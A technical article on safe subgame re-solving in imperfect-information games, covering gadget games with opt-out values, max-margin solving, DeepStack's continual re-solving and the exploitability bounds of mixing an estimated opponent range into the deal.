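Real solvers stop before reaching an exact solution. If the agent's strategy has a *V* that is ε above the minimum, the excesses of BV(*I*) over w(*I*), weighted by *q(I)*, add up to ε. Exploitability can then rise by at most *k*ε, where *k* is at most 1 in poker. The bound in the DeepStack supplement contains a similar term, plus two more for errors in the opt-out values.

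Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They computed an almost exact equilibrium, threw away its strategies for the second round, and kept only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame. With safe re-solving, exploitability shrank in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of CFR iterations. With unsafe solving, it leveled off at about 0.08 chips per hand. They then started from a poor blueprint, exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. After 2,000 iterations, safe re-solving reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.29, while unsafe solving ended at 0.39. Unsafe solving earned more against an opponent who actually played the blueprint, but only by about 0.004 chips per hand. The extra decision in the gadget game increased the running time by about 0.1%.

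### The safe strategies in Coin Toss

With opt-out values of 0 and 0.5, the agent needs 1 − 2*h* ≤ 0 and 1 − 2*t* ≤ 0.5. The solutions of the gadget game are therefore exactly the strategies that guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time. The agent can assign the remaining quarter of the probability to either guess or to forfeiting.

| Heads / Tails / forfeit | Margin with Heads | Margin with Tails | Exploitability |
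|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 (blueprint) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3/4, 1/4, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5/8, 3/8, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1/4, 3/4, 0 (equilibrium) | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The first four strategies are all safe, but they differ greatly in quality. One of them is the blueprint, so a solver may correctly return a strategy that forfeits a quarter of the time. Brown and Sandholm point out that the gadget game was originally meant to save storage. Burch and colleagues wanted to discard most of a strategy, keep a short summary, and rebuild a strategy during play that only had to be as good as the original. They estimated that this would make it possible to solve limit hold'em in less than 16 gigabytes, while the full strategy takes more than 200 terabytes.

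The equilibrium strategy fails the test even though nobody can exploit it. An opponent with a Heads coin can earn 0.5 against it by choosing Play, which is harmless in the full game but more than the 0 that the gadget game allows. Non-negative margins are therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

### Maximizing the smallest margin

In *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016) objected that a method that guarantees only non-negative margins may return the original strategy even when much stronger ones exist. Their alternative, max-margin solving, maximizes the smallest margin.

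In Coin Toss, the margins are 2*h* − 1 with Heads and 2*t* − 0.5 with Tails. Forfeiting increases neither margin, so *t* = 1 − *h* and the second margin becomes 1.5 − 2*h*. Raising *h* increases the first margin and lowers the second, so the smaller margin is largest when the two are equal. This happens at *h* = 5/8, where both are 0.25.

A linear program can maximize the smallest margin directly. An iterative solver such as CFR needs a different gadget game, in which the opponent chooses a hand instead of receiving one. Chance then deals the agent a hand from the agent's range, given the opponent's choice, and play continues as in the original subgame. The opponent cannot opt out, but each of its payoffs after choosing *I* is reduced by w(*I*). A best-responding opponent picks the hand with the smallest margin, so the agent does best by maximizing that margin.

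The max-margin method is also safe. The blueprint has a margin of 0 with every hand, so maximizing the smallest margin can't give a result below 0. Consequently, as Kubíček and colleagues state, every solution of the max-margin game also solves the gadget game with opt-outs.

Max-margin solving can also guarantee a strict improvement. If every best response to the agent's new strategy enters the subgame with a hand whose margin is positive, exploitability falls by at least that margin times the probability that the deal and the agent's choices let that hand reach the subgame. In Coin Toss, the best response enters the subgame with Tails. The margin for Tails is 0.25 and the coin lands Tails half the time, so exploitability falls by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.375.

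Guessing each face half the time would have halved exploitability to 0.25. Max-margin solving instead uses an eighth of the agent's guesses to lower the value of a Heads coin, which the opponent will sell anyway. The method takes only the subgame and the opt-out values as input, so it treats an improvement against either face as equally useful. Choosing among safe solutions is a separate problem, for which an estimate of the opponent's range becomes useful again.

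Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability in a smaller version of no-limit hold'em. For their blueprints, they grouped the roughly 1.3 million information sets after each flop betting sequence into a limited number of buckets, and then they re-solved without the grouping. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand for the larger of their two flop games.

| Buckets in blueprint | Blueprint | Unsafe solving | Gadget game with opt-outs | Max-margin |
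|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 |
| 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 77.9 |
| 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 |

Both safe methods improved every blueprint, and max-margin solving was the better of the two each time. Unsafe solving did much better than either safe method with the two coarser blueprints, but with the finest blueprint it made the agent almost ten times as exploitable. An agent usually can't tell in advance which case it is in, because measuring exploitability in the full-size game takes too much computation.

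### Re-solving at every decision

An agent that re-solves once can take its opt-out values from the blueprint. If it re-solves again later in the hand, it is no longer playing the blueprint and needs values that match the strategy it has been playing. DeepStack handles this with continual re-solving. Between decisions, it keeps its own range and one value for each opponent hand, which are enough to build the next gadget game. The opponent values become the opt-out values, and DeepStack discards each solution after choosing an action.

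At the start of the game, every hand in the agent's range is equally likely, and the opponent's value for each hand is what that hand is worth when dealt. After that, Moravčík and colleagues update the range and the values as follows.

- After the agent's own action, the new opponent values are those that the last re-solve computed for the position after that action. The agent updates its own range by Bayes' rule, using the strategy it has just computed.
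- After a chance card, the new opponent values are those that the last re-solve computed for that card. The agent removes from its range every hand that contains the card.
- After an opponent action, nothing changes.

The agent must update the limit on each opponent hand's value after it acts because its action reveals something about its own hand. A medium pair may do well for the opponent on average but badly when the agent bets. The agent must also update the limits after a card is dealt because the card changes what each hand is worth. An opponent with two hearts is far better off if a third heart arrives, so the agent couldn't meet a limit averaged over all cards.

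The opt-out values need no update after an opponent action, because the opponent chooses it. Suppose that before acting, the opponent could earn at most w(*I*) with hand *I*. Then no available action was worth more than w(*I*). After seeing the action, the agent re-solves with w(*I*) as the opt-out value. The previous strategy has no negative margin, so a solution with none exists, and that solution holds the observed action to at most w(*I*). The agent would have done the same after any other action, so the opponent still cannot earn more than w(*I*) with hand *I*.

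A best response to the Coin Toss blueprint earns 0.5 with either face. If the agent keeps these as the opt-out values after the opponent moves, the safe strategies are those that guess each face at least a quarter of the time. This set includes the equilibrium strategy, which the narrower set excluded because its opt-out value for Heads was 0. It also contains poor strategies, such as guessing each face a quarter of the time and forfeiting otherwise, but none has an exploitability above the blueprint's 0.5.

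An agent might instead solve each new position from scratch and play its part of whichever equilibrium it finds. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* warns that pieces of different equilibria do not combine safely. For example, suppose that after Play in Coin Toss, chance shows both players a red or a black card with equal probability, and the agent then guesses. The card does not affect the payoffs, so the agent is unexploitable as long as it guesses Heads 25% of the time on average over the two colors and Tails the rest of the time. One such strategy guesses Heads half the time after red and never after black, and another does the reverse. An agent that follows the first after red and the second after black guesses Heads half the time after either card, which makes it exploitable for 0.25.

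Carrying the values forward prevents this. If the agent's solution at Play was the first strategy, the opponent's values after red are 0 with either face. After black, they are 1 with Heads and −1 with Tails. Re-solving after red with those opt-outs forces the agent to guess each face half the time, and re-solving after black forces it to guess Tails, so its average strategy over the two colors is correct. Kubicek and colleagues require the same of their reinforcement-learning version, where both the opponent's values and the sampled hands must come from the networks that the previous re-solve produced.

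Errors do build up over a hand. With a network whose value estimates are off by at most ε and *T* CFR iterations per re-solve, Moravčík and colleagues bound exploitability after *d* re-solves by

(*d* + 1) · *c*₁/√*T* + (2*d* + 1) · *c*₂ε

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ depend on the game. Each re-solve adds a fixed amount to the bound, so the errors add up without compounding.

This theorem doesn't cover the version of DeepStack that played professionals. To act within about five seconds on one graphics card, that version considered only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. Local best response, the search for weaknesses that distinguished Act1 from Slumbot, provides evidence that DeepStack was still hard to exploit. With its most effective settings, the search won more than 3 big blinds per hand from each of three leading abstraction-based programs. Against DeepStack, it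 lost at least 0.35 big blinds per hand with every setting. This is strong evidence that DeepStack lacks the flaws such a search can find, but it doesn't rule out others.

Šustr and colleagues extended continual re-solving beyond poker. Poker players always know how many actions their opponent has taken, but in phantom tic-tac-toe, where players can't see each other's marks, a player doesn't know how many illegal moves the opponent has tried. One of the opponent's information sets can then contain both a position and a later position that follows from it, and the original gadget game may not be well defined. Their version places the opt-out only before the earliest positions in each set. In their experiments, exploitability fell as the agent got more time per move. Re-solving saved little work in phantom tic-tac-toe, however, because the only public information is how many moves the players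 have made. Every position at a given stage therefore belongs to the same public state, and the subgame is as wide as the whole game.

Poker has much smaller subgames, but the uniform deal still slows the solver. The solver works out which hands the opponent would bring by adjusting each hand's entry probability on every iteration, and most of the hands in the deal may be ones that a sensible opponent would have folded. Moravčík and colleagues found that this can take many iterations.

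## Dealing the opponent's hands from a mix of the estimated and the uniform range

An estimate of the opponent's range can shorten this process without removing the opt-outs. The supplement to the DeepStack paper suggests changing only how often the gadget game deals each hand to the opponent, so that the hands the agent expects come up more often but every possible hand still comes up sometimes. Moravčík and colleagues call this the conservative option, unlike a riskier one that sometimes forces the opponent into the subgame.

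### Why a uniform deal costs iterations

CFR starts with zero regrets, so in the first iteration the opponent enters the subgame half the time with every hand, and its range there matches the distribution its hands are dealt from. The solver updates the agent's strategy while it is still adjusting these entry probabilities. The agent's regret for an action is a sum over the opponent's possible hands, weighted by how often each one enters, so until the entry probabilities settle, the solver trains the agent's strategy against the wrong range.

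To see how the delay arises, suppose a tenth of the opponent's possible hands are strong, and the rest are weak hands that a sensible opponent would have folded earlier. Betting earns the agent 1 chip more than checking against a weak hand and 1 chip less against a strong one. With a uniform deal, if the opponent enters with every hand half the time in the first iteration, that iteration favors betting by ½ × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 chips. Even if the opponent then enters with every strong hand and opts out with every weak one, each later iteration favors checking by only 0.1 chips, because strong hands are a tenth of the deal. Canceling the first iteration therefore takes four more. If the opponent entered with every hand half the time for the first ten iterations, canceling those would take forty more.

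Weak hands may well stay in the subgame like this, because the regret that drives a hand out grows by the difference in value between opting out and entering, which can be tiny. When the opt-out values are the blueprint's best-response values, this difference is zero for every hand as long as the agent plays the blueprint.

DeepStack averaged only its later iterations, the last 500 of 1,000 on the flop and the last 1,000 of 2,000 on the river. This removes the early strategies from the average, but the regrets they produced still influence later iterations. DeepStack could not run many more iterations and still play at human speed, because a flop decision already took 5.9 seconds on average.

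### The mixed deal

Let *n* be the number of hands the opponent could hold, and let est(*I*) be the probability of hand *I* in the estimated range. The gadget game now deals hand *I* to the opponent with probability

*q(I)* = *b* · est(*I*) + (1 − *b*) · 1/*n*

where *b* is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer chooses. Given the opponent's hand, chance deals the agent's hand as before, and the opt-out values stay the same. With the blueprint's estimate for Coin Toss, 60% Heads and 40% Tails, and *b* = 0.9, the gadget game deals Heads 59% of the time and Tails 41%.

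In the made-up example, suppose the estimate puts all its weight on the strong hands. With *b* = 0.9, strong hands make up 91% of the deal, so on the first iteration the agent's regrets already favor checking, the right action, by ½ × (0.91 − 0.09) = 0.41.

(The deal in the gadget game of Burch and colleagues is only roughly uniform. A program can use that deal in place of 1/*n*, and the results below carry over.)

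The mixed deal changes one step of the algorithm. In each iteration, the solver updates the entry probability *e(I)* of every hand and then passes a range to the subgame. That range is proportional to *e(I)* with a uniform deal and to *q(I)* · *e(I)* with the mixed deal. The solver doesn't need to change the opponent's own regrets, because the deal weight multiplies the payoffs of entering and of opting out with a hand by the same factor, which cancels when CFR chooses actions in proportion to their regrets. The weight matters only for the agent's regrets, which add up results across different opponent hands.

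*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) gives pseudocode that works this way for Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess. In that game, players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. The code updates the regrets for entering without any weight, then multiplies each entry probability by the deal weight. DeepStack's published pseudocode has no such multiplication, so a programmer who copies it gets the uniform deal.

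The mixed deal differs from a warm start, which uses the estimate to set the entry probabilities for the first iteration and leaves the deal uniform. Kubíček and colleagues describe DeepStack's method as a warm start, but DeepStack's supplement describes changing the deal itself, which affects every iteration. A warm start is harmless in theory, because CFR converges from any initial strategy. Obscuro uses one elsewhere in its search, starting each new decision point with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates highest. At the opt-out decision, though, its effect fades quickly, because regrets determine the entry probabilities from the second iteration on, and a weak hand with a positive regret for entering comes back at full weight.

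### Why exact solutions remain safe

The safety proof for the original gadget game also covers the mixed deal, because it requires only that *q(I)* is positive for every hand. The formula for *V*, what a best-responding opponent earns on average, stays the same except for the new *q(I)*. In Coin Toss, 50/50, 59/41 and 95/5 deals all lead to the same safe strategies, which guess Heads at least half the time and Tails at least a quarter of the time.

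The opponent can also offset a skewed deal by entering the subgame more often with some hands than with others. Suppose the estimate gives Tails no weight, so that with *b* = 0.9 the gadget game deals Heads 95% of the time and Tails 5%. An opponent who always enters with Tails and enters one time in 19 with Heads has a 50/50 range inside the subgame. A wrong estimate can still slow the solver down, because it has to find an entry probability of about 5% for Heads instead of 100%.

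A hand with a weight of exactly zero is different, because its weight stays zero whatever the entry probability. If the agent used the estimate alone and the estimate gave Tails no weight, *V* would be max(0, 1 − 2*h*). Every strategy that guesses Heads at least half the time minimizes this, including always guessing Heads, which is exploitable for 0.75. Real estimates contain such zeros, as in Ganzfried and Sandholm's hand with the ten and the eight.

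If some strategy can meet all the opt-out values, the exact solutions are the same for every such deal, so the estimate doesn't improve them and affects only how the solver reaches them. Opt-out values from an approximate solve or a neural network may be too low for any strategy to meet, and then the deal changes the solutions.

In Coin Toss, suppose the opt-out values are 0 for Heads and −0.2 for Tails. If the agent never forfeits, then BV(Heads) = 1 − 2*h* and BV(Tails) = 2*h* − 1, which add up to 0. The opt-out values add up to −0.2, so the BVs must exceed them by at least 0.2 in total. The solver minimizes the expected excess by putting all of it on the face that the gadget game deals less often. With a 59/41 deal, that face is Tails, and the agent guesses each face half the time. With a 41/59 deal, it is Heads, and the agent guesses Heads only 40% of the time. So when an agent can't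 meet its opt-out values, its strategy depends partly on the estimate, even with the conservative mixture.

Zhang and Sandholm chose a mixed deal for Obscuro partly for this reason. Obscuro takes approximate opt-out values from its previous search and often can't meet them all. They explain that the uniform deal then roughly amounts to assuming that the opponent is equally likely to hold any of the hands whose opt-out values Obscuro has failed to meet. Their mixture gives more weight to the hands the previous search found likely, which they describe as more optimistic.

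### What an unfinished solve can cost

A positive weight for every hand protects the agent only if the solver finishes. Solvers stop early, and an agent that neglects a hand with a tiny weight loses almost nothing in the gadget game. The supplement doesn't quantify the possible loss in the full game, but a bound follows directly from the formula for *V*.

Let *v(I)* be the amount by which BV(*I*) exceeds w(*I*), or zero if it doesn't, and suppose the agent's strategy has a *V* at most *e* above the minimum. (This *e* is a number for the whole game, while *e(I)* above was an entry probability.) As with the original deal, the excesses then satisfy

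Σ *q(I)* · *v(I)* ≤ *e*

Every hand has a deal weight of at least (1 − *b*)/*n*, so replacing *q(I)* with that number can only lower the sum. Dividing by 1 − *b* then gives

Σ (1/*n*) · *v(I)* ≤ *e* / (1 − *b*)

The left side is the average excess under a uniform deal. A best-responding opponent can gain at most this amount times *k*, the probability that the deal and the agent's own choices lead to the subgame. An unfinished solve can therefore raise exploitability by at most *ke* with a uniform deal and *ke*/(1 − *b*) with the mixed deal, which is ten times higher when *b* = 0.9.

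In Coin Toss, suppose *b* = 0.9, *e* = 0.01, and the estimate gives Tails no weight. The deal weight of Tails is then 0.05, so its excess can be as large as 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. The excess reaches 0.2 if the agent guesses Heads 85% of the time and Tails 15%, which raises BV(Tails) from 0.5 to 0.7. An opponent who sells Heads and plays Tails then averages ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.6. This is 0.1 more than the blueprint's exploitability of 0.5, and the increase equals the limit of 0.01/(1 − 0.9). With a uniform deal and the same *e*, the excess for Tails could be at most 0.02 and exploitability at most 0.51.

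A slightly less accurate solve can lose all protection. Always guessing Heads gives Tails an excess of 0.5, which adds only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to the value the solver minimizes in the gadget game. A solver that stops within 0.025 of the minimum may therefore return the same strategy as unsafe solving.

In poker, with five public cards on the table, the opponent has 1,081 possible hands. With *b* = 0.9, a hand that has no weight in the estimate is dealt with probability 0.1/1,081, or once in 10,810 deals. If *e* is 0.001 big blinds, the opponent could gain as much as 10.8 big blinds with that hand, compared with about 1.1 under a uniform deal. The opponent rarely holds it, so the average loss is only 0.01 big blinds. But if *e* is 0.005, the limit on the average loss is 0.05 big blinds each time the deal and the agent's choices lead to the subgame. Moravčík and colleagues mention that professional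 players consider a win rate of 0.05 big blinds per hand sizable.

The full loss occurs only if all the agent's errors fall on hands that the estimate gives no weight. But an unfinished solve is likely to leave many errors there, because those hands have the least effect on the agent's regrets.

The limit is lower if the opponent has the expected hands. Suppose the estimate spreads its weight evenly over a tenth of the possible hands. With *b* = 0.9, each of these has 9.1 times its uniform weight, so an opponent who enters with only these hands can gain at most *ke*/9.1, or about 0.11*ke*, compared with *ke* under a uniform deal. For the same *e*, the mixture makes the agent about nine times more accurate against the hands it expects and up to ten times less accurate against the others.

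Moravčík and colleagues write that the conservative option keeps the same theoretical guarantees and can reach better approximate solutions in fewer iterations. The guarantee is the same in the limit, since *e*/(1 − *b*) goes to zero as *e* does, but at a fixed number of iterations it is weaker in the worst case. CFR's error bound shrinks like 1/√*T*, so making up for a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many iterations. DeepStack's neural networks also add errors to *e* that more iterations can't remove.

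### Choosing *b*

As the table shows, a larger *b* gives the solver a better starting range but allows larger losses on unexpected hands. The third column again assumes an estimate that puts all its weight on a tenth of the hands. The last column uses the Coin Toss example, where the estimate gives Tails no weight and the solver stops within 0.01 of the minimum.

| *b* | Smallest deal weight with 1,081 hands | Share of the deal on expected hands | Limit on the rise in exploitability | Highest exploitability in Coin Toss |
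|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,081 | 10% | *ke* | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,162 | 55% | 2*ke* | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10,810 | 91% | 10*ke* | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 108,100 | 99% | 100*ke* | 0.75 |

Most of the improvement in the starting range comes while the limit is still small. An even mixture raises the share of expected hands from 10% to 55% and only doubles the limit. Raising the weight on the estimate from 0.9 to 0.99 adds eight percentage points and multiplies the limit by ten. If the estimate is concentrated on fewer hands, the uniform deal starts further from the right range and a mixture helps more, but the limits in the fourth column stay the same because they don't depend on the estimate itself.

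DeepStack gives the estimated range a weight of 0.9, and Obscuro gives it 0.5. Neither paper reports a comparison of different weights. The table suggests that 0.5 is the better default for an agent that may face an opponent who has studied it, because that opponent will look for hands the agent neglects. A weight of 0.9 makes more sense if the estimate is reliable or the agent has very little time.

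### How DeepStack used it

DeepStack uses an estimated range only for its first decision in each betting round, when the part of the game it has to search is largest. The estimate comes from its last re-solve in the previous round. For its other decisions, it deals the opponent's hands from the uniform range.

DeepStack uses the conservative mixture when it acts second in the round. Its last re-solve predicted the opponent's play to the end of the previous round, but not the opponent's first action in the new one. In the earlier flop example, the estimate comes from the betting before the flop, so it doesn't account for the opponent's bet on the flop. Because the opponent can still opt out with any hand, the solver can correct for this by lowering the entry probability of hands with which the opponent would make that bet less often, such as the seven-six of hearts.

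When DeepStack acts first, the opponent can only have checked or called since the last re-solve, which covered both actions. Moravčík and colleagues consider the estimate good enough here to use the riskier option, which forces the opponent to enter the subgame part of the time. They set *b* to 0.9 for both options. In heads-up hold'em, the dealer acts second in every round after the first, and the players alternate as dealer. DeepStack therefore used the conservative mixture in the half of its hands where it was the dealer and the forced version in the other half.

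Mixing the two ranges requires a gadget game in which chance deals the opponent's hand. In max-margin solving, the opponent picks the hand, so there is no deal to change. DeepStack's designers also tried max-margin solving, but the gadget game with opt-outs did better in their early tests.

### Evidence that it helps

Moravčík and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the gain from the mixed deal. Their match against professionals and their search for weaknesses both tested the whole program. The supplement plots DeepStack's exploitability in one river subgame against the number of iterations, but it compares two kinds of opt-out values, not two kinds of deal.

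Obscuro, which beat the top-ranked human player of Fog of War chess 16–4, provides a more direct test. Half of its deal is uniform, and the other half follows the opponent's strategy from Obscuro's previous search. Zhang and Sandholm played it for 10,000 games at five seconds per move against a copy that differed only in using a fully uniform deal. The version with the mixture won 4,595, drew 1,478 and lost 3,927, a score of 53.3%. Obscuro with eight seconds per move scored 52.4% against itself with four seconds. The mixture therefore improved the score slightly more than doubling the thinking time did, which is a large gain for such a small change to the program.

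This result measures playing strength, and faster convergence is only one possible cause. Obscuro often can't meet all its opt-out values, so the deal also changes the solution it is heading for. It also builds its search tree while solving and chooses which positions to examine partly by their weighted entry probabilities, so the mixture directs its search toward likely positions. A poker solver with a fixed tree would not get that benefit. However, Obscuro switches to max-margin solving whenever the opponent opts out with every hand, so the deal matters in only some of its searches.

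The opponent in this test was also nearly the same program, so the estimate was about as accurate as it can be. The match gives little evidence of how the mixture performs against an opponent who deliberately plays differently from the estimate, which is where the mixture can lose the most. Obscuro as a whole has no worst-case guarantee either, because it leaves out parts of the subgame that are too large to search.

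*Student of Games* (2021) describes a program for games with and without hidden information that also uses the opponent's range from its previous search. It reports that this improves performance but gives no figure. Its formula mixes the ranges later, after the opt-out decision. The range inside the subgame is half the range that the opponent's entry probabilities produce and half the previous range. With the conservative mixture, the opponent can remove a hand from the subgame by always opting out with it, but in *Student of Games* the hand keeps half of its previous weight.

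## Forcing the estimated range on the opponent part of the time

With the conservative mixture, the opponent can still opt out with every hand, so the solver has to work out which hands a sensible opponent would bring into the subgame. The supplement to the DeepStack paper describes a second option, which Moravčík and colleagues call more aggressive, that takes part of this decision away from the opponent. It can speed up re-solving further if the estimate is good, but it loses the safety guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

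### The game and what the opponent loses

The aggressive mixture changes the start of the gadget game:

1. With probability *b*, chance deals the opponent a hand from the estimated range, and the opponent must enter the subgame with it.
2. With probability 1 − *b*, chance deals the opponent a hand from the uniform range. The opponent may opt out and receive w(*I*), or enter.
3. If the opponent is in the subgame, play continues as in the original game, and the agent can't tell which kind of deal it was.

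Call these forced deals and free deals. If the opponent enters with probability *e(I)* on a free deal, the range inside the subgame is proportional to

*b* · est(*I*) + (1 − *b*) · *e(I)*/*n*

Here *e(I)* multiplies only the uniform term, so each hand keeps at least its forced weight, whereas in the conservative mixture it multiplies both terms and the opponent can remove any hand completely.

The speedup also comes from this fixed part. The opponent's entry probabilities can still take many iterations to settle, but with *b* = 0.9, most of the range inside the subgame is fixed from the first iteration.

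Forcing is harmful when the estimate contains hands the opponent would not have brought into the subgame. In the earlier example, betting earns the agent 1 chip more than checking against a weak hand and 1 chip less against a strong one, and a tenth of all possible hands are strong. Suppose the estimate gives weak hands 60% of the weight, but the opponent has folded all of them. With the conservative mixture, the opponent opts out with the weak hands, only strong ones remain, and the solver learns to check. With the aggressive mixture and *b* = 0.9, weak hands still make up 59% of the range inside the subgame after the opponent has opted out with every one it can. Betting then looks 0.19 chips better than checking, although it earns 1 chip less than checking against the hands the opponent really has. More iterations only fit the agent's strategy more closely to the wrong estimate.

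A method called restricted Nash response applies the same device to the opponent's strategy in the whole game.

### Coin Toss with an estimate of 60% Heads

The blueprint of Brown and Sandholm gives an estimate of 60% Heads and opt-out values of 0 for Heads and 0.5 for Tails. With *h* and *t* the probabilities that the agent guesses Heads and Tails, a best-responding opponent earns on average

*b* · [0.6(1 − 2*h*) + 0.4(1 − 2*t*)] + (1 − *b*) · [½ · max(0, 1 − 2*h*) + ½ · max(0.5, 1 − 2*t*)]

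Every safe strategy gives the opponent 0.25 on the free deals, so the choice among them depends only on the forced deals. Those are 60% Heads, so the agent does best by guessing Heads as often as safety allows. A safe strategy has to guess Tails at least 25% of the time, so for any small positive *b*, the solver returns 75% Heads and 25% Tails. The opponent then averages −0.1 on the forced deals.

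The agent could go further and always guess Heads. This lowers the opponent's average on the forced deals from −0.1 to −0.2. But on the free deals, an opponent with a Tails coin now enters and wins 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the average there from 0.25 to 0.5. The switch therefore pays when

*b* × 0.1 > (1 − *b*) × 0.25

which means when *b* is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Both sides change in proportion to the extra guesses of Heads, so the agent doesn't settle anywhere in between. Below 5/7 it guesses Heads 75% of the time and its exploitability stays at the blueprint's 0.5. Above 5/7 it always guesses Heads, exactly as in unsafe solving, and its exploitability is 0.75.

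The threshold is also the point where the opponent loses the ability to produce the right range. In equilibrium, Heads makes up half the range after Play. The opponent gets closest to that by opting out with every free Heads coin and entering with every free Tails coin, which leaves Heads with a share of

0.6*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2)

At *b* = 5/7, this is exactly 50%. At *b* = 0.9, it is 57%, so guessing Heads is the better choice against every range the opponent can still produce. Moravčík and colleagues note that, in general, forcing could keep the opponent's strategy from reconstructing a correct range.

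Whether the extra 0.1 is worth the risk depends on how sure the agent is that the opponent follows the blueprint. Such an opponent chooses Play 5/8 of the time, so always guessing Heads gains 0.0625 per game over the 75% strategy. Against a best-responding opponent, it loses an extra 0.25 per game. If the agent meets only these two kinds of opponent, always guessing Heads is better only if more than 80% of them follow the blueprint.

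A more confident estimate lowers the threshold. If the estimated probability of Heads is *p*, with *p* above 50%, the agent stops playing a safe strategy once *b* exceeds 1/(4*p* − 1), which is 1/3 for an estimate of 100% Heads. At *b* = 0.9, any estimate above about 53% Heads makes the agent always guess Heads.

### How much the agent can lose

The same trade between forced and free deals gives a bound for every game. Let *U* be what a best-responding opponent earns on average on the forced deals, which is Σ est(*I*) · BV(*I*). As before, let *v(I)* be the amount by which BV(*I*) exceeds w(*I*), or zero if it doesn't, and let *D* be the average excess under the uniform range, Σ (1/*n*) · *v(I)*. On a free deal with hand *I*, the opponent earns w(*I*) + *v(I)*. The agent can't change the opt-out values, so the solver in effect minimizes

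*b* · *U* + (1 − *b*) · *D*

Now compare the solver's strategy with the best safe strategy, meaning the one with the lowest *U* among those that have no excess with any hand. Call its value *U*safe. Its *D* is zero, and the solver's strategy must score at least as well, so

*b* · *U* + (1 − *b*) · *D* ≤ *b* · *U*safe

and therefore

*D* ≤ *b*/(1 − *b*) · (*U*safe − *U*)

The difference in parentheses is the agent's gain from leaving the safe strategies if the estimate is right. Exploitability can rise by at most *k* · *D*, where *k* is again the probability that the deal and the agent's own choices lead to the subgame. At *b* = 0.5 the factor is 1, and at *b* = 0.9 it is 9.

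In Coin Toss, the gain is 0.1 and always guessing Heads has an average excess of 0.25. At the threshold of 5/7, the factor is 2.5, so the bound equals the actual excess, and no smaller factor would be valid in general. At *b* = 0.9, the bound rises to 0.9, but the actual excess is still 0.25 because the aggressive mixture never has a larger average excess than unsafe solving. Unsafe solving gives the lowest possible *U*, so if its *D* were also lower than the solver's, the solver would have chosen it. For large *b*, this second limit is usually tighter than the bound.

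Suppose that in a poker subgame, forcing lets the agent earn 0.01 big blinds more against the estimated range than any safe strategy could. At *b* = 0.9, a best-responding opponent may then gain up to 0.09 big blinds on average each time the deal and the agent's choices lead to that subgame. This gain can also be concentrated in very few hands. A hand missing from the estimate comes up only on free deals, and rarely even then, so the solver trades a large loss against it for a small gain against the other hands.

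Solvers also stop early. If the agent's strategy is within *e* of the minimum, the bound becomes

*D* ≤ (*b* · gain + *e*) / (1 − *b*)

which at *b* = 0.9 is nine times the gain plus 10*e*. For the conservative mixture, only the 10*e* is there. More CFR iterations shrink the 10*e* toward zero but do nothing to the part that comes from the gain. In Coin Toss with *b* = 0.9, the conservative mixture ends at a safe strategy and the aggressive one ends at an exploitability of 0.75, however long the solver runs.

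If the opt-out values are too low for any strategy to meet, there is no safe strategy to compare with. The same argument still works with any other strategy, and shows that the solver's average excess is larger than that strategy's by at most *b*/(1 − *b*) times the difference in *U*.

### Why DeepStack forced the range only when it acted first

DeepStack used an estimated range only for its first decision in each betting round. It used the aggressive mixture, with *b* = 0.9, when it acted first in the round and the conservative one when it acted second. Its designers trusted the estimate more when DeepStack acted first because the opponent could then only have checked or called since the last re-solve. A bet or raise would have made DeepStack re-solve again in the old round. DeepStack's search always includes checks and calls, but not every bet size, so Bayes' rule can account for the opponent's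 last action when it was a check or call.

This argument shows that the estimate is up to date, but not that the opponent plays as the last re-solve predicted. If the opponent calls with three of a kind where the solver predicted a raise, their range in the new round is stronger than estimated. According to the supplement, the guarantee no longer holds in that case.

The bound justifies DeepStack's choice better than its designers' own argument does. Suppose the last re-solve was exact. It then supplies the opponent's range at the start of the new round, the opt-out values, and a strategy for the agent to continue with, all from one equilibrium. (DeepStack doesn't store that strategy. Its neural network estimates the values the strategy would produce.) No other strategy gives an opponent with that range a lower expected value. The strategy also holds every hand to its opt-out value, because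 the opt-out values come from that strategy. So the best safe strategy is already the best strategy against the estimated range. The gain from leaving the safe strategies is therefore zero, and so is the bound, for every *b* below 1.

None of this depends on what the real opponent does. If no hand can earn more than its opt-out value, an opponent gains nothing by calling with the wrong hands. The aggressive mixture needs an estimated range that fits the opt-out values, which is a weaker condition than matching the opponent's actual range.

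In Coin Toss, suppose the opt-out values are the equilibrium ones, 0.5 for Heads and −0.5 for Tails, and the estimated range is the equilibrium range, 50% Heads. All mixtures of the two guesses then do equally well on the forced deals, so the free deals determine the strategy, and the agent correctly guesses Heads 25% of the time and Tails 75%. Small errors in the estimated range don't change this, but the tolerable error shrinks as *b* grows.

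| *b* | Estimates of Heads that still give the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% to 75% |
| 0.9 | 47.2% to 52.8% |
| 0.99 | 49.7% to 50.3% |

Above the upper limit, the agent always guesses Heads, and its exploitability jumps from 0 to 0.75. Below the lower limit, it always guesses Tails, which raises its exploitability to 0.25. The blueprint's 60% is within the limits for *b* = 0.5 but well outside them for *b* = 0.9.

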